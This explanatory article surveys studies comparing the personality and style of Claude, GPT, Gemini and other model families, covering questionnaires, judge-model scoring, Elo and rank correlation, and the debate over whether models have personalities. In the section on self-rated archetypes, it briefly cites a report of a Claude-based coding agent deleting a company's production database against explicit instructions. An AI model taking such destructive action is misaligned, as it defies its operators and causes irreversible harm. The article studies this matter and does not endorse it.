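# Comparative studies of personality and behavior across frontier model families

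## What is being compared when studies compare model families?

Comparative studies of model personality give the same questions or tasks to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, from several developers. They look for differences in how the models respond, not in how capable they are. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025, since revised to include models from 2026) gives a simple example. The researchers asked several models about the acronym HTTP, and every model deciphered it correctly, so a test that only marks answers right or wrong would score them all the same. But the answers differed in style. GPT-5.5, made by OpenAI, gave a very short answer. A Claude model, made by Anthropic, and a model from the developer Mistral wrote more engaging answers with more bold type and emojis, and Claude's was the wordiest.

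A model family is the series of models that one developer releases under one name, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. A version is one specific release within a family, such as GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A tier is a version's size and price class within its family, from small and cheap to largest. One product name can cover several models, so a study that reports results for "GPT-5" doesn't identify which model was tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (the document a developer publishes about a model's testing) lists six models under that name and matches each to a predecessor. For example, gpt-5-main succeeded GPT-4o, gpt-5-main-mini succeeded GPT-4o-mini, and gpt-5-thinking succeeded o3.

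A trait is a recurring feature of how a model responds, such as warmth or verbosity, rather than a capability. Findeis and colleagues also require that the feature distinguish one model's responses from those of other models on a given set of prompts, so politeness that every model showed equally would not count. Most comparisons aim to measure default character, which is how a model behaves when no instruction asks it to adopt a personality.

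### Where a model's manner comes from

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing. They then train it further on example answers and on ratings of its responses, which does much to shape its manner. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave six small open models questionnaires before and after this later training. The questionnaires covered self-regulation and the Big Five traits standard in human psychology (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). After the later training, the models scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness and one standard deviation lower on neuroticism. Their answers also varied less between runs on five of the six scales. Larger commercial models probably change in the same way.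 In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) think it highly likely that GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 share one pretrained base. If so, the marked differences between them come from later training.

A model's manner also depends on its instructions, including some that the user never sees. The Claude apps begin every conversation with a system prompt, a block of text that precedes the user's first message. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, this text supplies current information and encourages certain behaviors, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. Anthropic's updates to the prompt do not apply to the API, the programming interface that other software and most researchers use to reach the model. In a more visible example from an earlier version of the page, the app's prompt encouraged Claude to put code snippets in Markdown, a simple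 notation for formatting text.

The app and API versions of GPT-5 differed in more than their system prompts. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT-5 vs GPT-5 Chat, what's the difference?* quotes documentation describing GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in the API as a different model from the non-reasoning model in ChatGPT. According to Dartmouth's *Tips for Using the GPT-5 Family of Models*, GPT-5 also does not return Markdown by default in the API, because OpenAI wanted to accommodate developers whose software cannot display it. An empty system prompt does not guarantee that a model has no instructions. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found signs that GPT-5 receives hidden instructions about answer length even through the API, and asked OpenAI to document them. A study run through an API may therefore describe a somewhat different personality from the one app users encounter.

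### Self-reports, judged responses and observed choices

Self-report is the easiest evidence to collect. Researchers give a model a questionnaire and score its answers. The score measures how the model describes itself, which may not match how it behaves. Han and colleagues gave 12 models both questionnaires and behavioral tasks. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and barely half of those ran in the same direction as in humans. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) predicted behavior better by asking about one specific behavior, mainly when the model answered in the same conversation as the task.

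Judged responses come closer to what users see. The researcher collects answers to ordinary prompts, and a person or a judge model (a language model used as a scorer) decides which answer shows more of some trait. The same answers can be scored for many traits; Findeis and colleagues score 40. The method cannot show that anyone else shares the judge's idea of "friendly", and its results are relative to the prompts and models compared. The results also depend on how the researcher obtained the answers. Krishna and colleagues used a system prompt to tell each model to choose one of two named traits and adopt it without saying which, then had a judge model identify the choice. This measures which traits a model picks when given options, and those may differ from its default character.

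Observed choices need no judge, because the researcher counts what the model does. In one of the tasks that Han and colleagues adapted from psychology, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over when good cards earn points and bad cards lose them. In another, it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the same dilemma with a user's contrary opinion attached, and the researcher records whether it switches. These counts are hard to dispute as records of behavior in that task, but they are less certain evidence about other tasks, and small changes in wording can reverse the results. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, describes an experiment in which Oh and Demberg relabeled the options in a set of moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Many of the models' apparent moral preferences reversed.

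### Pairwise comparison, Elo scores and rank correlation

In a pairwise comparison, a judge decides which of two responses shows more of a trait, or which one it prefers. If a judge compares answers from models A and B to 100 prompts and picks A's as friendlier 70 times, A is friendlier than B on those prompts, though both may be curt. Findeis and colleagues favor this method because judges find it easier to pick the friendlier of two answers than to rate hundreds of answers on a consistent scale. They convert the votes into a score called strength, which discounts chance agreement and traits that seldom apply.

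With many contestants, researchers often turn pairwise results into Elo scores, a rating system borrowed from chess. If contestant A has rating R_A and contestant B has rating R_B, the expected share of wins for A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Equal ratings give each contestant an expected score of 0.5, and a 200-point lead gives the higher-rated one 0.76. After each contest, the winner takes points from the loser in proportion to how surprising the result was. If the maximum transfer is 32 points, a common setting, a contestant who beats an equal gains 16, and one rated 1000 who beats one rated 1200 gains about 24.

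The study by Krishna and colleagues compares traits within each model. For each model, 144 traits compete in pairs to be the one it adopts, over 10,256 trials. Since 144 traits form 10,296 possible pairs, each pair meets about once on average, and each trait takes part in about 142 contests. Every model has its own closed tournament, so a score of 1100 for "playful" means that playful beat most other traits in that model, not that the model is more playful than another model where the trait scored 1050. The order of the traits is therefore safer to compare across models than their scores.

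Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. The usual version, Spearman's, takes the difference d between the two ranks of each item and computes 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) for n items. Suppose model A ranks five traits in the order structured, precise, warm, playful, poetic, while model B ranks them structured, precise, playful, poetic, warm. Warm differs by two places, and playful and poetic by one each, so the squared differences add up to 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Individual traits can move a long way even when the correlation is high. Krishna and colleagues found a correlation of 0.831 between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, although "poetic" fell from 29th place to 124th.

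### What a fair comparison holds constant

A gap between two models' scores may come from the test conditions. To attribute it to the models, a researcher needs to match six conditions, or at least report where they differ.

- The tier. Krishna and colleagues set Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, beside GPT-5.1 to save money. They defend the choice with evidence that capabilities and error rates stay consistent across sizes within a family, which leaves open whether manner does.
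- The system prompt. Researchers can leave it empty, use one text for every model, or average over several, as Han and colleagues did with three.
- The sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into each word. A low temperature makes a model look more consistent than a high one.
- The reasoning effort, meaning how much working the model does before it answers. Exact matching is sometimes impossible. OpenAI (2026) lets ChatGPT users choose the level, while thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).
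- The harness, the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. This matters most for long tasks, where a model that can reread its own notes may act more steadily than the same model without them.
- The number of repeats. Models can answer the same prompt differently each time. Han and colleagues collected 27 answers to each questionnaire item, from three system prompts, three temperatures and three runs.

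These comparisons assume that the researcher knows which version is answering. Developers offer snapshots, which OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat* page describes as a way to lock in one version so that its behavior stays consistent. A model's name alone can mislead researchers. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick while an experimental model with nearly the same name was being rated on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between anonymous answers. Findeis and colleagues found the Arena model far more verbose, enthusiastic and engaging than the public one.

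Collecting more responses from one version cannot make up for testing too few versions. A thousand responses from GPT-5.1 give a precise estimate of how that version behaves, but they count as one observation of the GPT family, since the next release may behave differently. If versions within a family vary with standard deviation s_v, and responses within a version with standard deviation s_r, then a family average taken from k versions with n responses each has a standard error of √(s_v²/k + s_r²/(kn)). On a 100-point warmth scale with s_v = 10 and s_r = 20, one version with 1,000 responses gives a standard error of 10.0, while five versions with 20 responses each give 4.9 with a tenth as many responses in total.

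Two results suggest that s_v is not small. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, GPT-5.1 had a higher rank correlation with Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.906) than with its own predecessor GPT-4o (0.831). Kocielnik and colleagues measured how well 11 models' stated intentions matched their later behavior, and Claude models had both the highest result (Claude 4.5 Haiku, +0.75) and the lowest (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, −0.53). Published margins of error seldom account for this variation. Findeis and colleagues compute theirs by resampling the judge's votes, which shows how steady the result is for the version tested. Kocielnik and colleagues also resample the models when the claim is about models in general, and a claim about a family needs the same treatment.

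### The dispute over the word "personality"

Psychologists commonly define personality as a person's characteristic styles of thought, feeling and behavior. Writers on language models tend to leave out thought and feeling. Findeis and colleagues define a trait only in terms of responses, and they cite Nathan Lambert, who ties a model's character to the manner of its responses rather than their content.

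In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) object to the word "personality". They list six characteristics that psychologists expect of a personality trait: it is an internal disposition, lasts over time, holds across situations, distinguishes individuals, influences behavior, and aptly summarizes that behavior. They review research that applied Big Five tests to language models and conclude that the models fully meet none of the six. Scores shift with the wording of the prompt and with the conversational partner, most models give much the same socially desirable answers, and an item such as "I am the life of the party" has no clear meaning for a program. In a later paper, *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested 244 models from 49 families and found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores.

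Earlier papers raised similar doubts. *Identifying Multiple Personalities in Large Language Models with External Evaluation* (2024) concluded that personality in these models is not the enduring characteristic it is in people, and *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) called for a separate theory of "distributed" personality. The doubts are partly about what readers infer. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two opposite errors, treating a model as a unified subject with stable beliefs, goals and feelings, and claiming that it merely manipulates symbols.

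The working reply is that a trait is a pattern in outputs. Calling GPT-5.5 concise means that its answers are shorter than other models' answers to the same prompts, which anyone can check without a theory of what goes on inside. This seems right within limits, and the critics allow for it. Zierahn and colleagues find inconclusive or mixed evidence that models' traits last over time and influence behavior, which is weaker than finding that models lack these properties. They also encourage a search for stable characteristics specific to language models. The candidates include style and strictness in following instructions, which are close to what Findeis and colleagues already measure. But a pattern found on one set of prompts can't be assumed to hold on another until someone tests it there. Psychological labels also need more support than "concise" does. Lin holds that even a purely descriptive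 claim about a model requires evidence that the measure is reliable and captures what its name suggests. Word counts easily meet that standard, while measures of "warm" and "agreeable" need more evidence.

### Current versions and the versions studied

Most published comparisons predate Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic launched the two Claude models on November 9, 2026. They have the same capabilities, but Mythos is available only to organizations that pass Anthropic's verification. OpenAI's release notes show the two GPT models in use in ChatGPT in September 2026. The newest models that Findeis and colleagues tested include Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Krishna and colleagues, working in early 2026, used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Grok 4 Fast. *The Personality Illusion*, which appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading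 machine-learning conference, tested two commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025.

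## What do personality questionnaires show when models answer them?

Many questionnaire studies of language models use the Big Five, a set of broad personality traits. Psychologists found these traits by asking large numbers of people to describe themselves and others, then looking for descriptions that tend to go together. For example, people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves energetic, so both words count toward extraversion. Openness covers curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness covers order and persistence, agreeableness covers kindness and trust, and neuroticism covers worry and low mood. Everyone gets a score on all five traits rather than being assigned to a single type.

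The Big Five Inventory, a common version of the test, contains 44 short statements, and the respondent rates agreement with each from 1 to 5. Some statements describe the opposite of a trait, and the researcher scores these by subtracting the answer from 6. Someone who gives 5 to "is talkative" and 2 to "is reserved" therefore scores 5 and 4 on those statements, an average of 4.5 for extraversion.

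To test a model, a researcher puts the statements into prompts and asks for a number in reply. If each statement goes into a fresh conversation, the model cannot see its earlier answers and so cannot copy them. If the whole questionnaire goes into one prompt, the model can see its earlier answers as it writes each new one, and the full list makes the test easier to recognize. Some researchers present one statement at a time within a single conversation, which hides the later statements but leaves the earlier answers in view. The choice of method can change the measured profile more than switching to another developer's model does.

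### ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) gave questionnaires to ChatGPT with GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.0, each in two or three modes, in a therapy setting. They told each model that it was the client and the researcher was the therapist, then asked questions from a list written for human therapists, about the past, relationships, fears and self-criticism. They reassured the model throughout that it was safe and could trust them. In a second stage, they gave it about twenty self-report scales, including a Big Five test and screening tests for anxiety, autism, dissociation and shame.

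Khadangi and colleagues describe Grok as extraverted and conscientious, ChatGPT as introverted and less conscientious, and Gemini as introverted but disciplined and warm. Gemini had the most extreme clinical scores, including 38 out of 50 on an autism screening test that flags people at 32. Grok and Gemini also described their training as a painful childhood, and Gemini said the people who rated its answers were like strict parents. The researchers call this pattern "synthetic psychopathology" and do not claim that the models suffer.

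The scores depended heavily on how the questions were presented. When the models were given a whole questionnaire at once, ChatGPT and Grok often named the test and gave answers that indicated almost no symptoms, while Gemini's scores tended to rise.

| Model and mode | Format | Anxiety (0–21) | Worry (16–80) | Extraversion (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, standard thinking | One item at a time | 7 | 47 | 4.0 |
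| | Whole questionnaire | 0 | 16 | 4.4 |
| Grok 4 Expert | One item at a time | 7 | 27 | 4.8 |
| | Whole questionnaire | 0 | 16 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | One item at a time | 7 | 49 | 2.6 |
| | Whole questionnaire | 16 | 76 | 3.4 |

When given one item at a time, these three modes had identical anxiety scores. When given the whole questionnaire at once, Gemini scored in the range that clinicians call severe in people, while the other two scored zero.

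ChatGPT's introversion is no more robust. When given one item at a time, ChatGPT scored 2.1 on extraversion in extended thinking mode and 4.0 in standard thinking mode. Its conscientiousness scores were 2.8 and 4.1, respectively. Agreeableness and openness stayed above 4 for all three products in every condition with a reported score. The most stable traits are therefore the ones on which the products barely differ, and the contrast between an introverted ChatGPT and an extraverted Grok depends on a setting that users can change.

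A July 2026 revision adds 525 controlled sessions with two ChatGPT modes, two Grok modes and Gemini Flash. In one experiment, Khadangi and colleagues varied the interviewer's manner and then gave the GAD-7, the seven-question anxiety scale in the table, one question at a time. The average score was 13.1 after a warm therapy session and 0.04 after a neutral structured interview. The models identified the test in all 100 sessions of this experiment, so recognizing a test is not enough to produce low scores.

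Khadangi and colleagues attribute the gap to the interviewer's "relational stance", but the two prompts differed in role as well as warmth. The warm prompt made the model a therapy client, and the neutral prompt made it a "respondent". In another experiment, they varied role and warmth separately and counted themes such as shame, evaluation and training in the models' answers. The therapy role increased the count, while warmth either reduced it slightly or had no effect. The role therefore seems more likely than warmth to have caused the high anxiety scores, though nobody has tested the two separately on the GAD-7.

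The revision also argues that the models hold a stable "schema" of conflict about their training, which the therapy setting only brings out. The best evidence is that sessions kept 96.4% of the overall theme score when every question was asked in a fresh conversation. Khadangi and colleagues add that first answers contained as many themes with conversation history as without it, but a first answer has no history in either condition, so the results were almost bound to match. The themes also include plain mentions of training and limits, which a chatbot can accurately bring up when asked about its earliest days and the people who evaluate it. It is mostly this subject matter that persists, while the distress depends on the instructions. When the researchers asked for unemotional answers in the third person, shame disappeared from all 175 answers, while explicit mentions of training remained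 in 60%.

Claude declined to take part as a client. It said that it had no feelings or inner experience to report and turned the conversation to the researchers' wellbeing. Claude therefore has no scores, but its refusal is one of the clearest differences between model families in the study. The evidence comes only from the initial sessions, because the controlled experiments did not include Claude.

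### Self-ratings among fictional characters

In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues at the University of Vermont (2026) asked 22 models to place their own typical behavior on a scale from 0 to 100 between pairs of opposites, such as kind and cruel or orderly and chaotic. They asked each question in a separate call instead of conducting an interview. All 464 pairs came from an online quiz whose users had rated 2,000 characters from film, television and literature on the same scales.

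Earlier work had reduced the characters' ratings to six dimensions by singular value decomposition, a method that finds the directions along which a table of numbers varies most. The three main dimensions run from Fool to Hero, from Angel to Demon and from Traditionalist to Adventurer. To place a model in this space, Prama and colleagues subtract 50 from each of its ratings, divide by 100, and take a weighted sum of the 464 results for each dimension. They can then find the characters closest to the model.

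The commercial models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic all scored toward Hero and Angel. Characters with profiles close to GPT-5's included the android Data from *Star Trek* and Janet, the artificial assistant in *The Good Place*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.9 toward Hero and 2.0 toward Angel, compared with 3.3 and 4.2 for GPT-5. It also leaned slightly toward Adventurer, while GPT-5 leaned toward Traditionalist. Most of the Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, which anyone can download, scored near the middle or toward Fool. Qwen2.5-32B scored toward Fool and Demon, with a profile close to Macbeth's.

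A model's resemblance to Macbeth means little if its ratings don't fit together. Prama and colleagues tested this by predicting each of a model's ratings from its other 463, using the correlations found among the fictional characters, and then correlating the predictions with the actual ratings. The models they class as closed scored between 0.76 and 0.87. The open ones scored between about zero and 0.49, with Qwen2.5-32B the highest. Llama 4, which scored 0.08, rated itself kind and respectful but also traitorous and ferocious. Ratings this inconsistent don't indicate any archetype.

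Prama and colleagues attribute the contrast between open and closed models to how thoroughly developers trained them after pretraining, but their design does not isolate that cause. They describe DeepSeek V3, which scored 0.77, as open in their list of systems but group it with the closed models in their results. If it counts as open, it breaks the pattern. Most of the other open models are also much smaller than the commercial ones, although Llama 4 is large and still scored near zero. The paper also gives the sampling temperature as 1.0 for all models in one place and as 0 for the closed models in another. If the second is right, some of the noise in the open models' answers may come from their higher temperature.

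How extreme a profile looks also depends on how the ratings were produced. GPT-5's profile was more extreme than any fictional character's, but each character's rating is an average over many people, which pulls it toward the middle, while a model's rating is a single answer.

The study also compares what models claim with what they do. Two annotators read each developer's published principles and documentation and matched the qualities described there to trait pairs. Nearly all the models rated themselves as knowledgeable and competent, in line with those documents. They differed more on obedience, with Gemini 2.5 Pro rating itself closer to obedient and Grok 4 closer to rebellious. Prama and colleagues contrast these claims with public failures, including the invented court cases that a lawyer took from ChatGPT in *Mata v. Avianca* and an April 2026 report that a coding agent running on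 Claude had deleted a company's production database against explicit instructions. These incidents show that chatbots can fail at precision and obedience, but not how far any of the 22 models departs from its own ratings, because nobody measured those models' precision or obedience alongside the questionnaire.

### Whether the questions measure traits at all

Psychologists call a questionnaire reliable if it gives the same result when repeated and valid if it measures what its name suggests. Decades of evidence support the reliability and validity of personality questionnaires in people, but several of the assumptions behind that evidence fail for models.

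One assumption behind these questionnaires is that someone who agrees with a statement will disagree with its opposite. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that models often agree that they are both introverted and extraverted. Reversed scoring cancels this tendency to agree only when a scale has equal numbers of statements in each direction. The openness scale of the Big Five Inventory has eight ordinary statements and two reversed ones, on which an answer of 4 counts as 2. A model that answered 4 to everything would therefore score (8 × 4 + 2 × 2) / 10 = 3.6 and appear moderately open just because it agreed with every statement.

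Socially desirable answers, such as the unusually high agreeableness and low neuroticism that Han and colleagues give as examples, are harder to interpret than agreement bias because a polite, even-tempered assistant might truthfully describe itself that way. Only a comparison with the assistant's behavior can show whether the description is accurate. Whether or not the answers are accurate, the questionnaire does little to distinguish model families if they all give the same flattering ones.

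Trait scores also depend on the assumption that the statements under one trait measure the same thing. In human data, answers about talkativeness, energy and assertiveness correlate across people, which justifies averaging them into a single number. To run the same check on a model, researchers need many different respondents, so they prompt it to play many different people. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* did this and found that the answers did not separate into the five independent factors seen in people. Researchers can still compute an extraversion score from such answers, but it isn't clear that the score measures a single trait.

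Han and colleagues told models to adopt a highly self-regulated personality. The models' self-reported self-regulation rose, but their conscientiousness rose more, and their agreeableness and openness fell. In the models' default answers, all these traits had risen together.

The wording and order of the questions also matter. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* phrased the same items in three ways and found that models and people interpreted them in markedly different ways. In the largest test of this kind, *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) collected over two million responses from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used the Big Five Inventory, a test of "dark" traits such as narcissism, and questionnaires rewritten to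 suit language models. Changing the order of the questions alone shifted the scores substantially. Even models above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations of more than 0.3 on a five-point scale. Rewriting the questions for models did not make the scores more stable, and letting the model reason first or keeping the earlier conversation in view sometimes made the answers more variable. *LLMs and Personalities*, an earlier workshop paper, had also found that conversation history increased the variation.

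A spread of 0.3 is large next to the gaps that researchers report between families. If two models' trait scores each have a standard deviation of 0.3 across administrations, the difference between two single administrations has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42. A gap would then have to exceed roughly 0.8 points to be unlikely to arise by chance. The agreeableness scores in *When AI Takes the Couch* all lie between 4.3 and 4.7, so no two differ by more than 0.4 points. Averaging over many question orders would shrink the error, but most comparisons of commercial models don't do this.

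### The evidence for stable scores

The best case for questionnaires comes from a study by Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues at Cambridge and Google DeepMind, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2025). They tested 18 models and found that larger, instruction-tuned ones (models trained further to follow requests) gave reliable and valid scores under specific prompting conditions. The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) describes the same trend across three sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM model, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Serapio-García's team added short biographical descriptions to the prompts to get enough variation for the statistics. A high reliability score therefore shows that a model can portray a range of people consistently, but it is less direct evidence that the model has a consistent character when it isn't asked to portray anyone.

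*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured models without an assigned personality. It used the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, which has twelve questions and a maximum score of 60 for each trait, and it asked the questions one at a time with the answer options shuffled. The scores hardly changed over five trials in neutral conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 46 to 50 on openness and conscientiousness. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, with 44.7 on conscientiousness, and Claude had the lowest neuroticism score, at 28.0.

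The consistent scores across five repeats do not contradict Tosato and colleagues, who varied the order of the questions and the surrounding prompt. The repeats all used one neutral procedure, so they cannot show that an equally sensible procedure would give the same scores. Yu and colleagues also found evidence that it might not, by asking the questions again after telling the model to consider that it was in a bar, at work or at home, or that it had just lost a job or divorced. In the bar setting, Claude's score on at least one trait rose by more than 7 points. Some of this change comes from the models following instructions, since the prompt told them to take the setting into account.

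The agent framework around the model made a bigger difference. Yu and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on its own and inside the agent frameworks AutoGen and CAMEL. In AutoGen, the model's neutral profile looked more like those of Claude and Gemini than like its own profile outside a framework. From that neutral baseline, its conscientiousness score fell by almost 20 points in several locations, while the score of plain GPT-4o-mini typically fell by about 2. Questionnaire results from a bare model may therefore be a poor guide to a product built on it.

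### How a repeatable score can fail to predict behavior

Reliability sets a ceiling on prediction without guaranteeing any. In the standard formula from test theory, the correlation that a researcher observes between a questionnaire and a behavior is

r_observed = r_true × √(R_q × R_b),

where R_q and R_b are the reliabilities of the two measurements and r_true is the correlation they would have without error. With reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.64, even a perfect link would show up as only 0.72. But if r_true is zero, perfect reliability still gives zero. A model that always answers "strongly agree" to "I am considerate" has a perfectly reliable score, and that answer could be a learned phrase with no connection to how it treats a user.

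Experiments with assigned personalities show the gap between questionnaire answers and behavior most clearly, because the researcher knows what ought to change. Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable and then tested whether they gave way to a user's contrary opinion on moral dilemmas. Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply with all three versions of the instruction, but the models' tendency to give way changed little and inconsistently. Telling models to be self-regulated likewise changed their questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on their risk-taking in the card game.

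Self-reports and observer ratings can also diverge during a conversation. *Stable Personas* (2026) measured models with assigned personalities in both ways at the 6th and 18th turns. For strongly expressed personalities, self-reports changed by an average of only 0.2 points, while observer ratings fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the personality.

Han and colleagues found a weak overall link between models' default personality traits and their behavior on tasks, but it varied somewhat between models. They counted how often a trait and a behavior were related in the same direction as in people, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rate was 43% to 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the largest Qwen model. Only the last was clearly better than chance. Larger models may therefore describe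 themselves more accurately, though the study left out reasoning models, which now dominate the commercial families.

Using the direction found in people as the standard is also debatable. A model's self-report could predict its behavior well through a pattern that people don't share, and it would still count as a failure. The questions about one specific behavior that Kocielnik and colleagues used don't have this problem.

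More basically, these results don't measure how families differ. The percentages for individual models come from variation within each model, such as whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet took fewer risks under the prompts and temperatures where it also reported more self-regulation. If a model gives nearly the same self-report every time, its scores vary too little to correlate much with its behavior, so a very stable questionnaire score can make this test harder to pass. Comparing families requires evidence that models with higher scores behave differently from models with lower ones, and that takes many models. With the 12 that Han and colleagues tested, a correlation between a trait score and a behavior would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, and a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3, which is typical in humans, would usually go unnoticed.

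## How do judge models compare tone and traits, and what do they find?

Two recent comparisons of commercial model families use judge models but collect the answers differently. One has the tested models answer users' prompts directly, while the other first instructs them to adopt a trait. Their results conflict in places, and the conflicts help show what each comparison measures.

### Scoring 40 traits against GPT-4o

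Findeis and colleagues gave ten models the same 500 English prompts, which people had typed into Chatbot Arena between June and August 2024. The models were four Claude versions (3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7), the Chat versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3, and three Gemini versions (2.5 Pro, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro). They paired each answer with GPT-4o's answer to the same prompt. Discarding failed, refused and empty responses left 4,971 pairs.

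The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received each pair of answers in random order, along with a list of comparisons such as "has a friendlier tone" and "is more verbose". For each trait, it could pick either answer, pick both, or mark the trait as not applicable. The 40 traits cover format, tone, engagement and flattery, safety, and reasoning. Findeis and colleagues chose them from published research, online discussion of how models differ, and earlier automatic searches for differences. Scoring many traits in one call kept the cost of the paper's latest annotations to just under $150.

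The votes become a score through the formula

strength = κ × relevance.

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one answer over the other. The symbol κ stands for Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of how far two raters agree beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases in which they agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. One rater here is the judge. The other is a mechanical rule that always picks the tested model's answer. If the judge's choice for "friendlier" keeps matching the rule's choice, friendliness marks that model out from GPT-4o. The judge doesn't know which answer came from which model and sees them in random order, so chance agreement is 0.5.

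In an invented example, the judge compares 500 pairs of answers. It calls the model's answer friendlier in 210 pairs and GPT-4o's friendlier in 90, and finds no difference in 200. The judge and the rule agree in 210 of the 300 decided pairs, so p_o is 0.70 and κ is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40. Relevance is 300/500 = 0.60, and strength is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. Subtracting losses from wins and dividing by all the pairs gives the same number: (210 − 90) / 500 = 0.24.

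Multiplying by relevance gives rare traits low strength scores. If emojis distinguish only 25 of the 500 pairs and the model wins 24 of those, κ is 0.92 but strength is 0.046. A reader would seldom notice the difference, however consistent it is. But a strength near zero can mean either that two models behave alike or that few prompts could bring out the trait.

Findeis and colleagues had to fix chance agreement at 0.5 because the usual estimate, based on how often each rater picks each position in the stored data, fails here. The tested model always occupies the same position, so the estimate treats the mechanical rule as an extremely biased rater. Expected agreement then equals observed agreement, which makes κ zero or undefined for every model and trait.

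Strength measures how often a model shows more of a trait, but not how much more. GPT-5.1 Chat scored −0.85 on verbosity. If the trait applied to every pair, its answer was less wordy in 92.5% of them, but the score would be the same whether those answers were ten or three hundred words shorter. The experimental Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena scored 0.97 on verbosity against the public version, which is near the top of the scale.

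### Differences between Claude, GPT and Gemini

The table gives strength scores for six traits. A positive score means the model showed the trait more often than GPT-4o did. The 95% margins of error range from about ±0.02 to ±0.09.

| Version | Verbose | Structured formatting | Bold and italics | Friendly | Compliments the prompt | Ends with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.26 | −0.21 | −0.42 | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
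| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.04 | 0.19 | 0.32 | −0.09 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.34 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | −0.85 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −0.18 | −0.10 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | −0.58 | −0.47 | −0.43 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.14 |
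| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.65 | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.10 |

Gemini is the easiest family to tell apart from the others. All three Gemini versions scored higher than every Claude and GPT version on verbosity, structured formatting, numbered lists and the number of examples. They were also the least likely to end with a follow-up question. These gaps remain when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaces Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, but Gemini's apparent lead in confident statements disappears.

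Gemini's length, lists and examples probably reflect one habit, so they are better treated as one broad difference than as separate findings. A long answer has more room for examples and more need for headings. In a larger set of Chatbot Arena answers, the judge's votes for conciseness also tended to correlate negatively with its votes for structured formatting. The follow-up questions seem to be a separate habit, since longer answers don't obviously need fewer of them.

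Claude and GPT are much harder to separate. The range of scores for the four Claude versions overlaps the range for the three GPT versions on all 40 traits. For example, GPT-5 Chat used more bold type than any of the Claude versions, and GPT-5.1 Chat used less. Comparing only GPT-5.3 Chat with Claude Opus 4.7 would suggest that GPT is terse and plain while Claude formats heavily, but comparing GPT-5 Chat with Claude 3.7 Sonnet would suggest the reverse.

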